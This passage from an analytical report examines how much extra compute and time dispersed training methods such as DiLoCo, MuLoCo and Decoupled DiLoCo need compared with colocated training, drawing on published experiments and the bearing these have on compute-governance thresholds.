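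With eight replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than that of ordinary training at 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With four replicas, the gap shrank from 2.0% to 0.3%. With two, DiLoCo's loss went from 0.7% higher to slightly lower.

The researchers then trained models of 4 billion and 10 billion weights, using settings predicted from the smaller runs because trying many settings at these sizes would have taken too much compute. At 10 billion weights, the loss was 0.19% lower than with ordinary training when they used two replicas, and 0.29% higher when they used four. They did not train with eight replicas at either size.

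A separate set of runs varied H from 1 to 300. Surprisingly, synchronising at every step (H = 1) gave the worst results. A later experiment, described below, suggests part of the reason. Above H = 1, the loss rose with H, but less steeply for larger models. Other runs used 4 and 16 times the usual amount of data, with up to four replicas, and the gaps between methods stayed about the same. So over-training does not seem to make the penalty worse, at least for small numbers of replicas.

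### From a loss gap to a compute multiplier

Charles and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their ordinary runs, which is a formula that predicts the loss L from the number of weights N:

L = 18.129 × N^−0.0953

The conversion takes three steps (own calculation):

1. Training takes about 6 operations per weight per token. With 20 tokens per weight, the training compute C is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N².
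2. N therefore grows with the square root of C, so the loss is proportional to C^−0.0477.
3. If one ordinary run has a loss r times that of another, it used r^(1/0.0477) times less compute. The exponent is about 21.

At 2.4 billion weights, the DiLoCo run with eight replicas reached a loss of 2.351 and the ordinary run reached 2.326, a ratio of 1.0107. Raising that ratio to the power of 21 gives a compute multiplier of 1.25, meaning the DiLoCo run used 1.25 times the compute an ordinary run would have needed to reach 2.351.

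As a rule of thumb based on the exponent, making up for each 1% of extra loss takes about 23% more compute. The table applies this conversion to selected results, listing the loss gap first and the compute multiplier second.

| Weights | One replica | Two replicas | Four replicas | Eight replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1%, 0.98 | +0.7%, 1.15 | +2.0%, 1.51 | +3.9%, 2.23 |
| 180 million | −0.2%, 0.95 | +0.2%, 1.05 | +1.1%, 1.25 | +2.3%, 1.62 |
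| 550 million | −0.3%, 0.94 | +0.2%, 1.03 | +0.8%, 1.17 | +1.7%, 1.42 |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4%, 0.92 | −0.1%, 0.97 | +0.3%, 1.06 | +1.1%, 1.25 |
| 4 billion | −0.2%, 0.95 | −0.2%, 0.96 | +0.3%, 1.06 | not trained |
| 10 billion | −0.2%, 0.96 | −0.2%, 0.96 | +0.3%, 1.06 | not trained |

The gaps and multipliers are own calculations from the published losses. Rounding in those losses can shift a multiplier by about 0.01.

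The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the extra compute needed when synchronisations are further apart. In the original DiLoCo experiment, raising the gap (H) from 50 to 1,000 steps increased perplexity by 2.9%. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so loss rose by about 1.1%, which would take about 25% more compute to offset (own calculation). Training runs over the internet have used longer gaps than the Google study did. INTELLECT-1, for example, synchronised every 100 steps, according to Epoch AI. The multipliers in the table therefore somewhat understate the extra compute that DiLoCo needs in such runs.

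All of these runs were small. The 10-billion-weight model took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/800 of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP (own calculation).

### Why the multiplier rises if some loss is unavoidable

Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss will remain however much compute a developer uses. Researchers call this the irreducible loss. The power law above leaves it out, which implies that the loss would fall towards zero if the model kept growing. This may be why the formula gives a loss of 2.02 for ordinary training at 10 billion weights, while the measured loss in the Google data was 2.09 (own calculation).

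In *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted a law that includes this term. Their study, done largely at Meta, repeats the Google comparison with different data and adds runs with 16 replicas. It covers more than 2,200 training runs, again with H = 30 and 20 tokens per weight. They tuned every method at five sizes from 150 million to 3.1 billion weights, then trained a few models with 15 billion weights using predicted settings. In the best fit, the irreducible loss was 1.711, and the rest of the loss in ordinary training fell in proportion to C^−0.195.

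Their result for eight replicas at 3.1 billion weights can be converted both ways. DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.181 and ordinary training 2.145.

- **With no irreducible loss.** A power law drawn through the smallest and largest of their tuned ordinary runs has an exponent of −0.064. The multiplier is (2.181 ÷ 2.145)^(1/0.064), or 1.30.
- **With an irreducible loss of 1.711.** Only the part above 1.711 counts, which is 0.470 for DiLoCo and 0.434 for ordinary training. The multiplier is (0.470 ÷ 0.434)^(1/0.195), or 1.51.

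The gap of 0.036 is 1.7% of the total loss, but 8.3% of the part that compute can still remove. Both percentages are our own calculations. The removable part shrinks as models grow, so a gap that stays at 0.3% of the total loss will take more and more compute to close.

The higher figure may be too high. The 15-billion-weight models reached lower losses than the fitted law predicted, and Thérien and colleagues conclude that the irreducible loss is probably below 1.711. A lower value would bring the two figures closer together.

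Between 4 billion and 10 billion weights, the loss in ordinary training fell more slowly than the power law predicts. Using the slope between those two sizes slightly raises the compute multiplier for four replicas at 10 billion weights, the size of Google's largest run, from 1.06 to 1.09 (own calculation).

### Does the penalty disappear in larger models?

Every column in the Google table falls as the models grow from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, which suggests that DiLoCo's disadvantage may shrink with scale. Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate power law for each number of replicas, and the DiLoCo laws are all slightly steeper than the one for ordinary training. If these trends continued, DiLoCo would eventually catch up.

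For four replicas, the fitted law is L = 19.762 × N^−0.0992. It predicts the same loss as the ordinary law at N = (19.762 ÷ 18.129)^(1/0.0039), or about 4 billion weights. The losses match at about 2.5 billion weights for two replicas and 10 billion for eight (own calculation). At 10 billion weights, four replicas should have reached a loss about 0.36% lower than ordinary training.

The loss gap between four-replica and ordinary training stopped shrinking at about the model size where it was expected to reach zero. The four-replica loss was 0.26% higher at 2.4 billion weights, 0.27% higher at 4 billion and 0.29% higher at 10 billion. (The paper gives 0.18% for the 4-billion-weight model, but its losses of 2.230 and 2.224 differ by 0.27%.)

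This does not prove that the penalty is permanent. The two largest sizes were trained only with predicted settings, and the choice of settings can affect the loss more than the number of replicas does. At 10 billion weights, DiLoCo with one replica reached a loss of 2.103 with one set of predicted settings and 2.086 with another. That difference is equivalent to about 19% of the compute (own calculation), three times the penalty in question. The crossing point is also uncertain, because the two lines are almost parallel and a small error in either would move it a long way. The formulas for both lines predicted losses more than 3% too low at 10 billion weights, so they are unreliable for estimating a gap of 0.3%.

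The paper has another formula that covers all the DiLoCo runs at once:

L = 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

Under this formula, going from one replica to eight raises the loss by 2.4% at every model size. When Charles and colleagues held back the results for the 2.4-billion-weight models and tried to predict them, the formula was off by 0.44% on average. A version that let the effect of the number of replicas change with model size was off by 0.25%. The smaller error suggests that the penalty shrinks as models grow within the range they measured, but it is weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

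The replication by Thérien and colleagues found less promising results than the original for small numbers of replicas, but more promising results for large numbers. The table shows DiLoCo's loss relative to that of ordinary training, with both using AdamW.

| Weights | Two replicas | Four replicas | Eight replicas | 16 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.0% | +1.1% | +2.8% | +5.3% |
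| 416 million | −0.5% | +0.6% | +1.9% | +4.7% |
| 914 million | −0.5% | +0.3% | +1.6% | +3.4% |
| 1.8 billion | +0.4% | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.6% |
| 3.1 billion | +0.5% | +1.0% | +1.7% | +3.3% |

DiLoCo's relative performance worsened above 914 million weights with two or four replicas, but barely changed with eight. Thérien and colleagues say they don't know why their results differ from Google's, but suggest that differences in data, tuning and loss measurement may explain it.

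With 16 replicas the gap kept falling, and at 15 billion weights it was much smaller. Its exact size is unclear because two tables in the paper give different losses for the same runs. The gap is 0.4% according to one table and 1.0% according to the other. None of the 15-billion-weight runs had been tuned.

On this evidence, the penalty falls steeply as models grow from very small to about a billion weights. After that, it levels off in some experiments and keeps falling in others. Two replicas carried almost no penalty in Google's largest runs, but no tuned experiment above 3 billion weights shows four or more replicas matching ordinary training.

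### The baseline that DiLoCo beats

In the Google study, DiLoCo with a single replica reached a lower loss than ordinary training at every model size when both were well tuned, even though a single replica has no others to synchronise with. At 2.4 billion weights, its loss was 0.4% lower, equivalent to a compute multiplier of 0.92.

The gain comes from the outer optimiser. After every 30 ordinary steps, the single replica still applies a Nesterov momentum step to its total movement over those steps. This resembles an older method called Lookahead. The outer momentum keeps the weights moving in directions they have followed for many rounds, whereas AdamW's own momentum mainly covers the last ten or so steps. Thérien and colleagues hypothesise that the outer step also encourages successive updates to point the same way. That would explain why they saw a smaller gain with a different inner optimiser,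 whose steps already pointed in similar directions.

A developer with a colocated cluster can use the same trick. It needs some extra memory but no second site. At 10 billion weights, two replicas beat ordinary training by 0.19%, but one replica reached exactly the same loss as two, 2.086. The improvement came from the optimiser, and splitting the run in two did not change the loss.

Measured against one replica, the multipliers at 2.4 billion weights rise to 1.06 for two replicas, 1.15 for four and 1.36 for eight. At 10 billion weights they are 1.00 for two and 1.11 for four (own calculation, with the same exponent of 21). This stricter baseline also explains why Epoch AI's figure is higher than most in the first table. Epoch AI estimates from the same Google data that going from one node to eight takes 1.5 times the compute, which is about right for a model of 550 million weights and rather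 high for one of 2.4 billion.

All the multipliers above compare each method at its own best batch size, but a developer who wants to finish quickly needs larger batches to spread the work over more chips. In the Google study, ordinary training deteriorated quickly as batches grew beyond the best size, while DiLoCo was much less sensitive. DiLoCo would therefore look better against a colocated run with an oversized batch, sometimes even with eight replicas. But one-replica DiLoCo also tolerates large batches, so a developer with a colocated cluster could get the same benefit.

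### Can a different inner optimiser shrink the penalty?

Thérien and colleagues replaced AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser, inside each DiLoCo replica and called the result MuLoCo. Muon updates a whole table of weights together, rather than scaling each weight's step separately as AdamW does, and evens out the update so that no single direction dominates.

They had noticed that when AdamW replicas average their changes, much of the movement cancels out, and more of it cancels as replicas are added. The changes made by Muon replicas were more similar to one another. The table below shows the results at 3.1 billion weights. Each method is compared with ordinary training using the same optimiser. The multipliers use the law with an irreducible loss of 1.711 (own calculation).

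| Replicas | AdamW: loss gap | AdamW: multiplier | Muon: loss gap | Muon: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.5% | 1.12 | −0.1% | 0.99 |
| 4 | +1.0% | 1.27 | +0.5% | 1.14 |
| 8 | +1.7% | 1.51 | +1.3% | 1.37 |
| 16 | +3.3% | 2.15 | +1.7% | 1.53 |

Muon reduced the penalty at every number of replicas, with the largest reduction at 16. The advantage is less certain at 15 billion parameters, where the 16-replica Muon run had a loss 1.4% or 2.8% higher than ordinary Muon training, depending on which of the paper's two tables is right. Either figure is larger than the corresponding gap for AdamW.

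*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, October 2026) extended the comparison to 96 replicas and two more optimisers, SOAP and SPlus. Both use past gradients to find the directions where the noise is concentrated, then rescale the update to spread the noise evenly. The models had 178 million and 512 million weights, with H = 30. The table shows the results for the larger model. Its last two columns compare the best dispersed run at each number of replicas with the best ordinary run, which used SOAP.

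| Replicas | AdamW | Muon | SOAP | SPlus | Best against best ordinary run | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.7% | +1.1% | +0.6% | 0.0% | +0.6% | 1.14 |
| 32 | +5.3% | +3.5% | +2.1% | +0.6% | +2.1% | 1.56 |
| 64 | +8.9% | +5.9% | +3.4% | +1.4% | +3.2% | 1.95 |
| 96 | +12% | +7.7% | +4.4% | +2.1% | +3.9% | 2.2 |

We calculated the multipliers ourselves, using the exponent of 21 from the Google data. The two SOAP baselines in this study imply an exponent of about 22, which would make the multipliers slightly higher.

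The first entry in the AdamW column helps confirm the Google study's result, because a different team using different data found the same 1.7% gap for eight replicas at about the same model size.

The lower entries are much worse. With 64 replicas and AdamW, the 512-million-weight model finished with a loss of 2.881. An ordinary run of the 178-million-weight model reached 2.880 with 8.3 times less compute (own calculation from the weights and tokens), so the multiplier was about 8. This estimate doesn't depend on a scaling law. Poor tuning accounted for some of the extra compute. In a separate test, Belilovsky and colleagues made AdamW's running averages span more steps to suit the smaller batches, which lowered the loss to 2.849 and the multiplier to roughly 6.

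By comparison, SPlus seems to need almost no extra compute, but only relative to its own ordinary training, which was worse than SOAP's. A developer with a colocated cluster would choose SOAP. Compared with that baseline, SPlus with 96 replicas still needs about 2.2 times the compute, though this is far less than AdamW would need.

The study also found that the replicas' drift between synchronisations, which most researchers had blamed for DiLoCo's lower quality, accounted for only a small part of the gap. Belilovsky and colleagues removed nearly all drift by averaging the 178-million-weight replicas after every step. With AdamW and 64 replicas, the loss was still 9.6% above that of ordinary training, compared with 11.4% when the replicas synchronised every 30 steps (own calculation from the reported losses).

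The remaining cause is the order of operations. In ordinary training, the optimiser rescales the gradient after it has been averaged across the whole batch. In DiLoCo, each replica's optimiser rescales its own gradient before averaging. Each replica processes only a small share of the batch, so its gradient is noisy, and AdamW's rescaling distorts noisy gradients in a way that averaging cannot undo. Adding replicas makes each share smaller and each gradient noisier, which would explain why the number of replicas matters more than H. It may also partly explain why Google's runs with H = 1 did badly, though those runs used outer momentum and these did not.

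Developers can also recover some of the lost quality after averaging. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) introduced IsoLoCo, which keeps AdamW inside the replicas but evens out the averaged change before the outer step. Belilovsky and colleagues found that, with the longer AdamW memory, IsoLoCo reached a loss of 2.702 with 64 replicas of a 512-million-weight model. That is 2.1% above ordinary AdamW training, equivalent to a compute multiplier of about 1.6 (own calculation). IsoLoCo adds almost no memory, whereas SOAP and SPlus need considerably more than Muon. A large data centre can divide that extra memory among its chips, but a small site may not be able to.

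These newer results come mostly from one research community in Montreal. Eugene Belilovsky and Benjamin Thérien co-wrote the MuLoCo, IsoLoCo and October 2026 papers. The October 2026 paper also tested only two small models, with 178 million and 512 million weights. Google found much higher penalties at about those sizes than at 2.4 billion weights. However, all four optimisers in the table lost less at 512 million weights than at 178 million.

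### When similar loss hides worse abilities

Every multiplier so far rests on the assumption that two models with the same loss are equally good. Early tests gave little reason to doubt this. According to Charles and colleagues, the original DiLoCo paper and OpenDiLoCo, a 2024 open-source version by Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, both reported results on standard tests comparable to or better than those of ordinary training. The largest of these models had 1.1 billion weights, and Charles and colleagues add that the early papers did not carefully examine how the results change with model size.

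In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (November 2025), Acker and colleagues added DiLoCo to nanochat, a small open-source project for building a chatbot from start to finish. DiLoCo achieved a competitive loss in pretraining, but the finished chatbot did worse on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. Running all the later training stages in the ordinary way from the DiLoCo-pretrained weights did not restore the lost performance. They attribute this to an irreversible drift in how the model represents information.

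If that happened generally, multipliers based on loss would be too low, and no simple conversion could correct them. But nanochat is one small system, and the result could come from how Acker and colleagues set up DiLoCo.

*MuLoCo* offers a partial check on larger models. At 3.1 billion weights, 16 replicas with Muon averaged 54.5% on seven standard tests, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. The largest drop was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. The score there fell from 37.2% to 29.5%. At 15 billion weights the averages were much closer. Dispersed training averaged 65.9% with Muon and 65.7% with AdamW, compared with 66.8% and 66.2% for ordinary training. It again did worse on some tests, including MMLU, where it scored about two points lower with Muon and three with AdamW. These models also had higher losses than their baselines, so unlike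 the nanochat result, their lower scores do not show damage that loss fails to measure.

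## How much longer does a dispersed run take?

A dispersed run takes longer when its chips sit idle, waiting for data to cross the long-distance links or for sites that have slowed down or failed. This delay is in addition to the extra operations that the compute multiplier measures. Developers can recover some of the time by adding chips, but only up to a point.

### Waiting for transfers

If each of the H steps in a DiLoCo round takes t seconds and the exchange that follows takes s seconds, then:

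utilisation = H × t ÷ (H × t + s)

Charles and colleagues give a minimum for the exchange time when M sites average their changes as efficiently as possible:

s = 2 × (data ÷ bandwidth) × (1 − 1/M) + latency

"Data" is the size of one full set of weight changes. Ignoring latency, an exchange between two sites takes as long as sending one full set. An exchange among eight sites takes 1.75 times as long, and adding more sites always keeps it under twice as long.

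If the sites keep training for w seconds after the exchange starts, they wait only for the remaining s − w seconds, or not at all if w is larger than s. This wait replaces s in the first formula.

In the earlier example, a model with 10 billion weights trains for 50,000 steps. If the run is split between two sites on a 1-gigabit link, with each step taking 5 seconds and H set to 100, the sites compute for 500 seconds per round. A full set of changes is 40 GB at 32 bits per number and takes 320 seconds to send. At 4 bits per number, it takes 40 seconds.

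| How the exchange overlaps with training | Utilisation, 32-bit numbers | Utilisation, 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 61% | 93% |
| One exchange, overlapping with 5 steps | 63% | 97% |
| Eight fragments, each overlapping with 5 steps | 81% | 100% |
| One exchange, overlapping with the whole round | 100% | 100% |

All the utilisation figures are this report's own calculations. In the first row, each round has 500 seconds of training and 320 seconds of communication, so utilisation is 500 ÷ (500 + 320), or 61%, and the run takes 4.7 days instead of 2.9. Overlapping a single 320-second exchange with five training steps hardly helps, because the steps last only 25 seconds. Streaming DiLoCo does better because it sends the data in eight fragments and overlaps each one with a separate 25 seconds of training. Each fragment takes 40 seconds to send, so training still pauses for 15 seconds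 eight times per round.

Overlapping the exchange with the whole round removes the waiting in this example, but the shared update then arrives a full round late. Kale, Douillard and Donchev (2025), in *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo*, reduce the harm from this delay by replacing each site's old contribution to the average with its latest one. In their simulation of a model with 100 billion weights and 4.9-second steps, ordinary training needed a link of 471.5 gigabits per second, compared with 1.4 when exchanges overlapped with a single step and 0.4 when they overlapped with a whole round.

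In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, the sites average their weights in the background while the next round runs, and can also swap their latest changes in random pairs before each outer step. No site works from out-of-date weights, but the sites start each round from slightly different ones. In models of up to about a billion weights, training progress was comparable with DiLoCo's, and in some cases nearly the same.

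### How fast do the links need to be?

Charles and colleagues used the simulator from the Streaming DiLoCo paper to estimate the bandwidth three models would need. The table gives their estimates in gigabits per second for two levels of utilisation.

| Method | 10 billion weights, 50% | 95% | Llama 3 (405 billion), 50% | 95% | DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 104.8 | 222.3 | 126.5 | 323.8 | 323.8 | 686.6 |
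| DiLoCo, H = 10 | 16.0 | 152.6 | 19.3 | 184.2 | 49.4 | 390.7 |
| DiLoCo, H = 50 | 3.0 | 41.0 | 3.6 | 59.6 | 7.5 | 126.5 |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 1.4 | 23.3 | 2.0 | 33.9 | 4.3 | 72.0 |
| DiLoCo, H = 300 | 0.5 | 9.1 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 1.7 | 28.1 |

At 50% utilisation, ordinary training of Meta's Llama 3 needs about 127 gigabits per second of bandwidth, while DiLoCo at H = 300 needs 0.7, which is 180 times less. But a run at 50% utilisation takes twice as long as one that never waits for communication. At 95% utilisation, DiLoCo needs 13.3 gigabits per second, only 24 times less than ordinary training needs at the same utilisation (own calculations).

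The formula shows why high utilisation requires a much faster link. Without overlap, an exchange can last as long as the computing at 50% utilisation but only a nineteenth as long at 95%, so the link has to be 19 times faster. The requirements in the DiLoCo rows with H of 50 or more come close to that ratio. They would be much lower with overlap, which these rows appear to leave out.

DeepSeek-V3 needs a link at least twice as fast as Llama 3 does. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, but the sites still have to exchange all of them. The simulation also assumes shorter steps for it (20 seconds, compared with 26 for Llama 3), so each exchange has to finish sooner.

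Latency, the fixed delay before data starts to arrive, hardly matters when synchronisation is rare. In the two-site example, a delay of 100 milliseconds adds 0.1 seconds to an exchange that takes 320 seconds. This adds 50 seconds over the run's 500 synchronisations, whereas ordinary training would synchronise 50,000 times and take 83 minutes longer (own calculation). Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also finds that latency has no significant effect, because sending the data takes several orders of magnitude longer than a signal's round trip. This doesn't apply to models split between sites, which exchange data at every step.

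### Slow and failed sites

The formulas above assume that every site finishes its round at the same moment. In standard DiLoCo, sites that finish early wait for the slowest one. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* adds that the exchange can go only as fast as its slowest link, and that one broken link can abort it and force a retry.

Hardware failures are routine in large runs. According to Rahman, Meta counted 419 in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. An ordinary run has to stop after each failure, at least until the system reorganises to continue without the failed chips.

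*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's answer. Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into independent groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model, and adds a central synchroniser that runs on ordinary processors. The model is split into 24 fragments, and one is due for synchronisation at each step.

1. Each learner trains without waiting for anyone. After every step, it reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since its last update of each fragment.
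2. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser waits for a minimum quorum of learners to report. In most of the experiments the quorum was one.
3. The result isn't needed until two steps later, so the synchroniser uses part of the spare time as a grace window, in which more learners can report.
4. It averages the fragments it has received, giving each learner a weight of tokens × (tokens ÷ steps).
5. It applies the outer optimiser and sends the new fragment to the learners, which overwrite their own copies.

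Suppose one learner has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps. A second learner that has processed only 12 million tokens, in 12 steps, gets half the first learner's weight. A third that lost half its chips and needed all 24 steps to process 12 million tokens gets a quarter (own calculation). An offline learner gets zero weight and copies the current state from a healthy learner when it returns.

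The grace window was essential. The team trained a model of 2 billion weights on eight learners with two kinds of TPU, Google's AI chip, and made the learners' speeds vary further. When the run waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. A quorum of one raised this to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window brought the score back to 37.0 with no loss of speed.

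### Can loose coupling save time?

Decoupled DiLoCo simulated much larger clusters, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average. It measured goodput, the percentage of the cluster's time that goes into useful steps. Both missing and waiting chips lower goodput. When chips fail, an "elastic" run can continue without them after a pause of tens of seconds.

| Learners | 150,000 chips | 300,000 | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
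|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, not elastic | 72% | 57% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| One, elastic | 88% | 80% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Eight | 98% | 96% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Sixteen | 99% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

If each of 2.4 million chips fails on average once a year, one fails every 13 seconds (own calculation). A single elastic learner is therefore often still reorganising after one failure when the next occurs. With sixteen learners, a failure interrupts only a sixteenth of the chips. Goodput rises from 40% to 86%, so the same number of operations takes less than half the time.

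*Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the method (Douillard 2026), makes the contrast look larger by comparing 88% with 27%. The 27% figure is for a run that isn't elastic, so the fairer comparison at 1.2 million chips is with 58%.

Whether this saves time overall depends on how much extra compute the learners need. The main quality test trained a model of 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens with eight learners. With no failures, the model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, against 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. With failures at the rate simulated for 1.2 million chips, it averaged 69.8 and 58.6, against 69.7 and 59.4 for ordinary training. A mixture-of-experts model also came close to its baseline.

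The same 5-billion-weight model did not become a worse chatbot after further training, unlike the nanochat model that Acker and colleagues studied. It scored 35.4 on school mathematics, compared with 23.8 for the ordinary model. But it scored lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, with 18.6 against 21.4. *MuLoCo* also found one of its larger drops on MMLU, so factual knowledge may suffer more than the averages suggest.

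The evidence for sixteen learners, which gave the best goodput, is weaker. The team tested them only on a model of 2 billion weights trained on 26 billion tokens. Even without failures, their average score on image tests was 33.6, compared with 38.2 for ordinary training. The team expects larger models and more data to close such gaps. The paper reports test scores rather than final losses for these comparisons, so the gaps can't be converted into a compute multiplier.

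Google's earlier measurements offer a more cautious estimate. They imply a compute multiplier of 1.25 for eight replicas at 2.4 billion weights. Multiplying this by the ratio of the two goodputs gives the time multiplier (own calculation):

- At 150,000 chips: 1.25 × 88 ÷ 98 = 1.12
- At 300,000 chips: 1.25 × 80 ÷ 96 = 1.04
- At 600,000 chips: 1.25 × 69 ÷ 94 = 0.92
- At 1.2 million chips: 1.25 × 58 ÷ 88 = 0.82

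On these assumptions, eight learners start to save time between 300,000 and 600,000 chips. But the assumed rate of one failure per chip per year is pessimistic. At the rate Meta saw, a chip fails about once in 5.7 years, which would raise that range to between 1.7 and 3.4 million chips (own calculation: 50,000 hours ÷ 8,760 hours per year, times the earlier range). If eight learners need no extra compute, as Google's newer tests suggest, they save time at every size in the table.

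The time saving comes from loose coupling, so a company with a huge colocated cluster could get it by dividing the cluster into learners. Dispersing the run would then save no time, but it might add very little. In one test, the team trained a model of 12 billion weights on eight learners spread across the United States, and the steps took about as long as when all the learners were in one data centre. Douillard reports that the links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second and that the run was more than 20 times as fast as conventional methods. The paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved enough bandwidth for the conventional run.

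### When more chips stop helping

A developer facing a slow run can add chips, either to process a larger batch at each step or to finish the same batch sooner.

Larger batches mean fewer steps for the same amount of data, but beyond the critical batch size, extra tokens in a batch improve the update very little. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* cites a 2024 estimate by Zhang and colleagues that the critical size is 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the total number of training tokens. For the 200 billion tokens in the two-site example, that is about 3.6 million tokens (own calculation), so the example's batches of 4 million are already at the limit.

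Extra chips could then speed up the run only by shortening each step. Doubling the number of chips could cut a step from 5 seconds to 2.5, and the computing in each round from 500 seconds to 250, but the exchange would still take 320 seconds. Without overlap, a round would shrink from 820 seconds to 570, so twice the chips would make the run only 30% shorter. Even if the exchange overlapped with computing for the whole round, utilisation would fall from 100% to 78% (own calculations: 570 ÷ 820 and 250 ÷ 320).

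DiLoCo partly makes up for this because it tolerates larger batches. The best batch size for a model of 2.4 billion weights is about 3.3 times larger with four replicas than with ordinary training, according to the formulas that Charles and colleagues fitted (own calculation). A developer with enough chips could finish in correspondingly fewer steps. The paper finds DiLoCo faster even on very fast networks partly because it assumes that the number of chips grows in proportion to the batch size. The time multiplier holds the number of chips fixed, so it doesn't include this gain.

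Colocated clusters also reach a limit, but only at very large scales. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a three-month run could grow to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP before moving data inside the cluster seriously reduced utilisation. That is 200 times the threshold in California's SB 53 (own calculation).

Loosely coupled runs are better than ordinary training at using chips that are free only some of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo simulated a day-night cycle in which extra chips were available for half of the operations. Doubling the number of learners during those periods cut training time by 25%, which is what perfect use of the extra chips would achieve (own calculation: half the work at normal speed and half at double speed). With the same extra chips, ordinary training became 2% slower, because it had to pause to copy the model to new sites and then synchronise over slower links.

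### How long is a run worth continuing?

The other option is to accept a longer run. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argues that this has a limit for a developer trying to train the best model by a given date. A developer who starts later has less time but can buy better chips. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends on that date yields compute in proportion to L × e^(−gL). This is greatest when L = 1/g, so a developer planning a longer run would get more compute by starting later.

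Better training methods and growing budgets are also reasons to wait, so their growth rates add to that of hardware:

T = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + software growth + investment growth)

Rahman applies the formula to recent rates of progress and to a world under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. The numbers in brackets are continuous rates, the natural logarithms of the yearly factors (own calculation).

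| | Recent rates | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.37× a year (0.31) | 1.06× a year (0.06) |
| Efficiency of training methods | 3× a year (1.10) | 1.5× a year (0.41) |
| Spending on the largest runs | 3.5× a year (1.25) | 1.03× a year (0.03) |
| Sum of the rates | 2.67 | 0.49 |
| Longest useful run | 4.5 months | 740 days |

A run that must finish in 137 days (4.5 months) needs 5.4 times as many chips as one of the same size that can take 740 days (own calculation: 740 ÷ 137). A colocated run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second (about 40% of peak), needs about 2,110 chips to finish in 137 days and 390 to finish in 740. With a time multiplier of 1.5, and if extra chips could make up all the lost time, a dispersed run would need about 3,170 chips for the shorter deadline and 590 for the longer one. A dispersed run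 with about two years to finish would therefore need far fewer chips than a colocated run with 4.5 months (own calculations).

The two-year figure depends on a guess about how well the treaty would work. Rahman chose the rates after corresponding with the treaty's drafters, who want to stop progress in chips and training methods, but he assumes the treaty would only slow it. The rate for training methods affects the limit most. If methods improved by 10% a year instead of 50%, the limit would be about 5.5 years (own calculation: 1 ÷ (0.06 + 0.10 + 0.03), using unrounded rates). Rahman also points out that a longer illicit run gives enforcers more time to detect it, which would push developers towards shorter runs.

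The 4.5-month figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI now estimates the limit at 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. This estimate excludes budget growth because developers can add newly bought chips during a run. Excluding budget growth from the treaty case as well gives about 788 days, so the shorter run would need three times as many chips instead of 5.4 times as many (own calculation).

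Developers don't seem to plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, written by a student in a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch AI, examined 95 runs. On average they used chips that were two and a half years out of date. The longest run took six months, which was within most of the limits calculated from the formula at the time, but the student found little sign that developers chose their schedules to get the most compute per dollar. In a reply, Epoch AI agreed that developers mainly weigh further improvement against the disadvantages of a late release, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

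The formula describes when a later run would overtake an earlier one, which matters mainly to developers competing for the best model. A volunteer group, or a government that wants a model with a particular level of ability, could let a run continue for years if it didn't mind others having better models by the end.

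## What losses have real dispersed training runs shown?

Controlled experiments usually run on reliable machines, so they measure little besides the effect of synchronising less. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for open training over the internet, lists three things a colocated run relies on: a very fast network with a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one owner. Most of the experiments described so far lacked only the fast network. The largest internet runs also lacked the stable pool of hardware, which causes additional losses.

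### Models trained over the internet

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI |
| Weights | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Method | DiLoCo, H = 100 | DeMo, every step | SparseLoCo, H = 30 |
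| Bits per number sent | 8 | – | 2, plus 12 for the position |
| Who could take part | Approved participants | Approved participants | Anyone |

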